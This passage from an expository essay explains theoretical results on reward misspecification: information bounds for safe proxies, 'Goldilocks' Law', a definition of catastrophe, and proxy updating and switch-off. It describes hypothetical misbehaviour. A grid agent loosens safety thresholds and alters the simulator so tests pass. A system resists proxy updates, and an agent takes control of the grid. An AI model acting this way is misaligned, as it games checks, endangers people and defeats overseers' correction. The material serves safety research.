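bits ≥ (1/p) × [ V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)) ]

The bracket is a KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables, one with probability V of "yes" and the other with probability q.

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a toy case. Each outcome is safe with probability q, and safe outcomes are worth 1 and unsafe ones 0, so the primordial value is q. The outcomes are split at random into 1/p groups. The environment makes one group attainable, also at random, and the designer must fix the proxy before learning which group it is. The system then brings about the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. To reach V, the designer needs a proxy whose top-scoring outcome is safe in a share V of the groups on average.

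If the proxy carries no information about a group, the top-scoring outcome in that group is safe with probability q. By a standard inequality, raising this probability to V takes at least as many bits of information about the group's rewards as the bracket gives. Because rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the requirements add up over all 1/p groups. Concentrating on a few groups can't reduce the total, because each further improvement within a group takes more bits than the last.

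With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the bracket is about 2.33 bits:

| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a thousand | 2,300 bits |
| 0.01 | one in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.0001 | one in a million | 5.6 million bits |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on attainability. Making attainability a million times smaller multiplies the requirement by a million, while making the baseline term a hundred times smaller multiplies it by only 2.4.

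If a safe proxy needed 2.3 million bits, the largest dataset mentioned earlier could in principle supply them, since it has 15 million comparisons and each carries up to one bit. But a reward model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds only about 1.1 trillion bits, so no amount of training data could make it safe if a safe proxy needed 2.3 trillion.

Marklund and colleagues argue informally that attainability is very low. In their example, a coding agent maintains software for a company, and an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Any one record is very unlikely to be attainable, so a safe proxy would need a contingency plan covering "perhaps millions or billions" of outcomes. They suggest that specifying each outcome might take terabytes. However, the bound depends on how many bits it takes to point to some safe outcome, not to describe it in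 full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, pointing to one takes about seven bits, however long its record is, and the requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

Marklund and colleagues also describe what a failure might look like. A coding agent manages an electricity grid, and its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who thought of either trick could easily rule it out, but they argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

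### Can the proxy generalise?

The bound assumes that the rewards for different outcomes are independent, which rules out learning about many outcomes from a few examples. But someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others.

Marklund and colleagues answer with a second theorem that allows limited generalisation. They divide outcomes into known categories, where every outcome in a category has the same reward and rewards are independent across categories. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance that a capable system could reach the category. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, with a deterministic environment, either every outcome in a category is attainable or none is, so a category is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

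That step is open to doubt. Suppose a category contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the chance that any is attainable is also one in a million, and the requirement stays at 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable, and the requirement drops to 3.7 bits.

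For broad categories, something closer to independence seems more realistic. "The grid runs normally" covers an enormous number of logs. Changes in weather and demand would make any particular log impossible in most environments, but a competent operator could nearly always produce some log in the category. But a category that broad may contain outcomes people would judge very differently, such as a grid that runs normally because the agent has taken control of it. The theorem requires equal rewards within each category, so a designer can't simply choose categories broad enough to make the bound small. How far real preferences generalise is an empirical question, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to later work.

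The bound also assumes a perfect optimiser. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, and such a model may not be optimising any objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open the question of when such systems are safe. Their claim that the results apply to any objective from a modern development pipeline is therefore about what would happen if a system fully optimised that objective, not about how current systems will behave.

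### Light pressure on a weak proxy

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However few bits a designer can provide, some proxy within that limit, optimised to some limited degree, gives a better expected result than acting without information.

The system starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone with no information. It then maximises the proxy reward multiplied by λ, minus the KL divergence from that starting point, so a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. The theorem requires only that these initial policies may turn out to differ in true reward.

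To prove it, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. A small enough η keeps the information within any budget. By the usual exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the rate at which expected true reward increases with λ, when λ is zero, is

η × (average variance of true reward among the starting policies)

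The noise drops out because it is independent of the true reward. If the policies can differ in true reward, its variance is positive, so a little optimisation pressure helps, though the gain may be tiny. Suppose there are two equally likely starting policies, one with a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The variance is 0.25, and with η = 0.01, a λ of 0.1 raises the expected true reward from 0.5 to about 0.50025.

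When the conditions of both theorems hold and the information falls short of the bound, the constructed proxy must have a turning point, because it beats blind action under light pressure but leads to catastrophe under unlimited pressure. This result doesn't locate the turning point or give a designer a way to find it. It also doesn't guarantee that light pressure helps with a proxy the designer already has, whose errors may depend on the true reward. For example, the proxy in the opening section that favoured mediocre answers did harm from the first step of selection.

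### A different definition of catastrophe

The primordial value depends on what a supremely capable system with an arbitrary goal would do, which nobody has observed. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replace it with a definition that doesn't rely on such facts about the environment. They had used a baseline of this kind in an early version of their other paper. They also reject random action as a reference point, because it is harmless in some environments and could be disastrous in others.

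Their new *baseline value* is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the expected true reward of a course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. To make "unrelated" precise, they take the probability distribution over courses of events that the shortest computer program can describe, and draw from it independently of the preferences. Performance is *η-catastrophic*, for an η between 0 and 1, if

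performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

This η is unrelated to the one in the constructed proxy. The definition applies when the baseline value is the higher of the two, and η then measures how much of the difference the agent has destroyed. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than they would be without it, but its η is close to zero. The earlier definition had only one threshold.

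In a worked example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, with one place that people like and another that they dislike. The world starts near the good place because of past human effort, and continued effort moves it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is zero, so an agent that reduced the total to 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic. An agent that froze the world at its starting position would score 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic, even though it would destroy nothing that people had built. A designer who uses this scale still has to decide how high η must be for an outcome to count as a catastrophe.

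Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft to argue that the orthogonal value is as bad as it should be. A player has spent a long time building a city on a grid of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 types of block. Filling the cells at random takes only 12 symbols of Python, not counting the program's standard opening and closing, and almost certainly leaves no city. A program that short couldn't plausibly describe a city the designer would like, or one the designer would hate, such as a city of giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore also far better than what a malicious agent would achieve. This argument is informal too, and it depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the shortest program produces the ideal city. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological, but they don't know of a fundamental reason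 why simple distributions in ordinary languages should be bad.

The new definition doesn't come with a new bound on information. To extend the earlier bound to this definition, someone would have to prove that a capable system with too little information about people's preferences ends up well below the baseline value, towards the orthogonal value.

Marklund and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the bound's assumption that what is attainable reveals nothing about what is desirable. They point out that the present state of the world reveals a lot about human preferences, because people have improved it, continue to improve it, and evolved to suit it. For example, the air contains oxygen, and people want oxygen. The state of the world also affects what a system can attain, so what is attainable and what is desirable are probably not independent in practice.

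### Changing the objective during operation

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system should keep learning the designer's preferences while it operates. It can learn from the designer's corrections as it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and look for evidence of those preferences in its surroundings.

In the toy case, most of the 2.3 million bits cover groups of outcomes that never become attainable. If the designer could wait to see which group was attainable, the same calculation would require only 2.3 bits. This assumes that the designer can judge an outcome before it happens, or at least before it is irreversible. Marklund and colleagues haven't proved that continual updating averts catastrophe, and they call for research on when it does.

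Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove some guarantees for their own model. One remedy is to make the system hold constant every feature the proxy ignores. If the proxy also values the remaining features correctly, any gain in proxy reward is then a real gain. But in the recommender example, the starting state already uses all the resources, so the system couldn't do anything. It is also hard to build a system that leaves a large and unknown set of features alone.

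The other remedy is to let the designer change the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system might sacrifice a huge amount of well-being for a tiny amount of revenue before the first check. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume instead that the system doesn't waste resources, so it reduces an ignored feature only to increase a rewarded one. They show that the designer can then guarantee improvement by rewarding the features that currently matter most, provided the system changes the world only a little between checks.

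At the start of the recommender example, a little more revenue is worth 64 times as much as the same increase in well-being. The designer should therefore reward revenue at first and stop when both features reach 5. If the system moved ten units between checks, the designer would next see revenue at 12 and utility at −28. With more than two features, the designer can combine the two remedies by rewarding only the most and least valuable features at each step and holding the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually reaches the best possible state if returns diminish smoothly.

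These guarantees require much more of the designer than the weekly retraining that Bai and colleagues used for their reward model. The designer must know which features matter most at every check, including those the proxy ignores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the system must also not interfere with the updates. A capable system that cared only about its current proxy could have a reason to interfere, because switching to a new proxy would usually lower its score on the current one.
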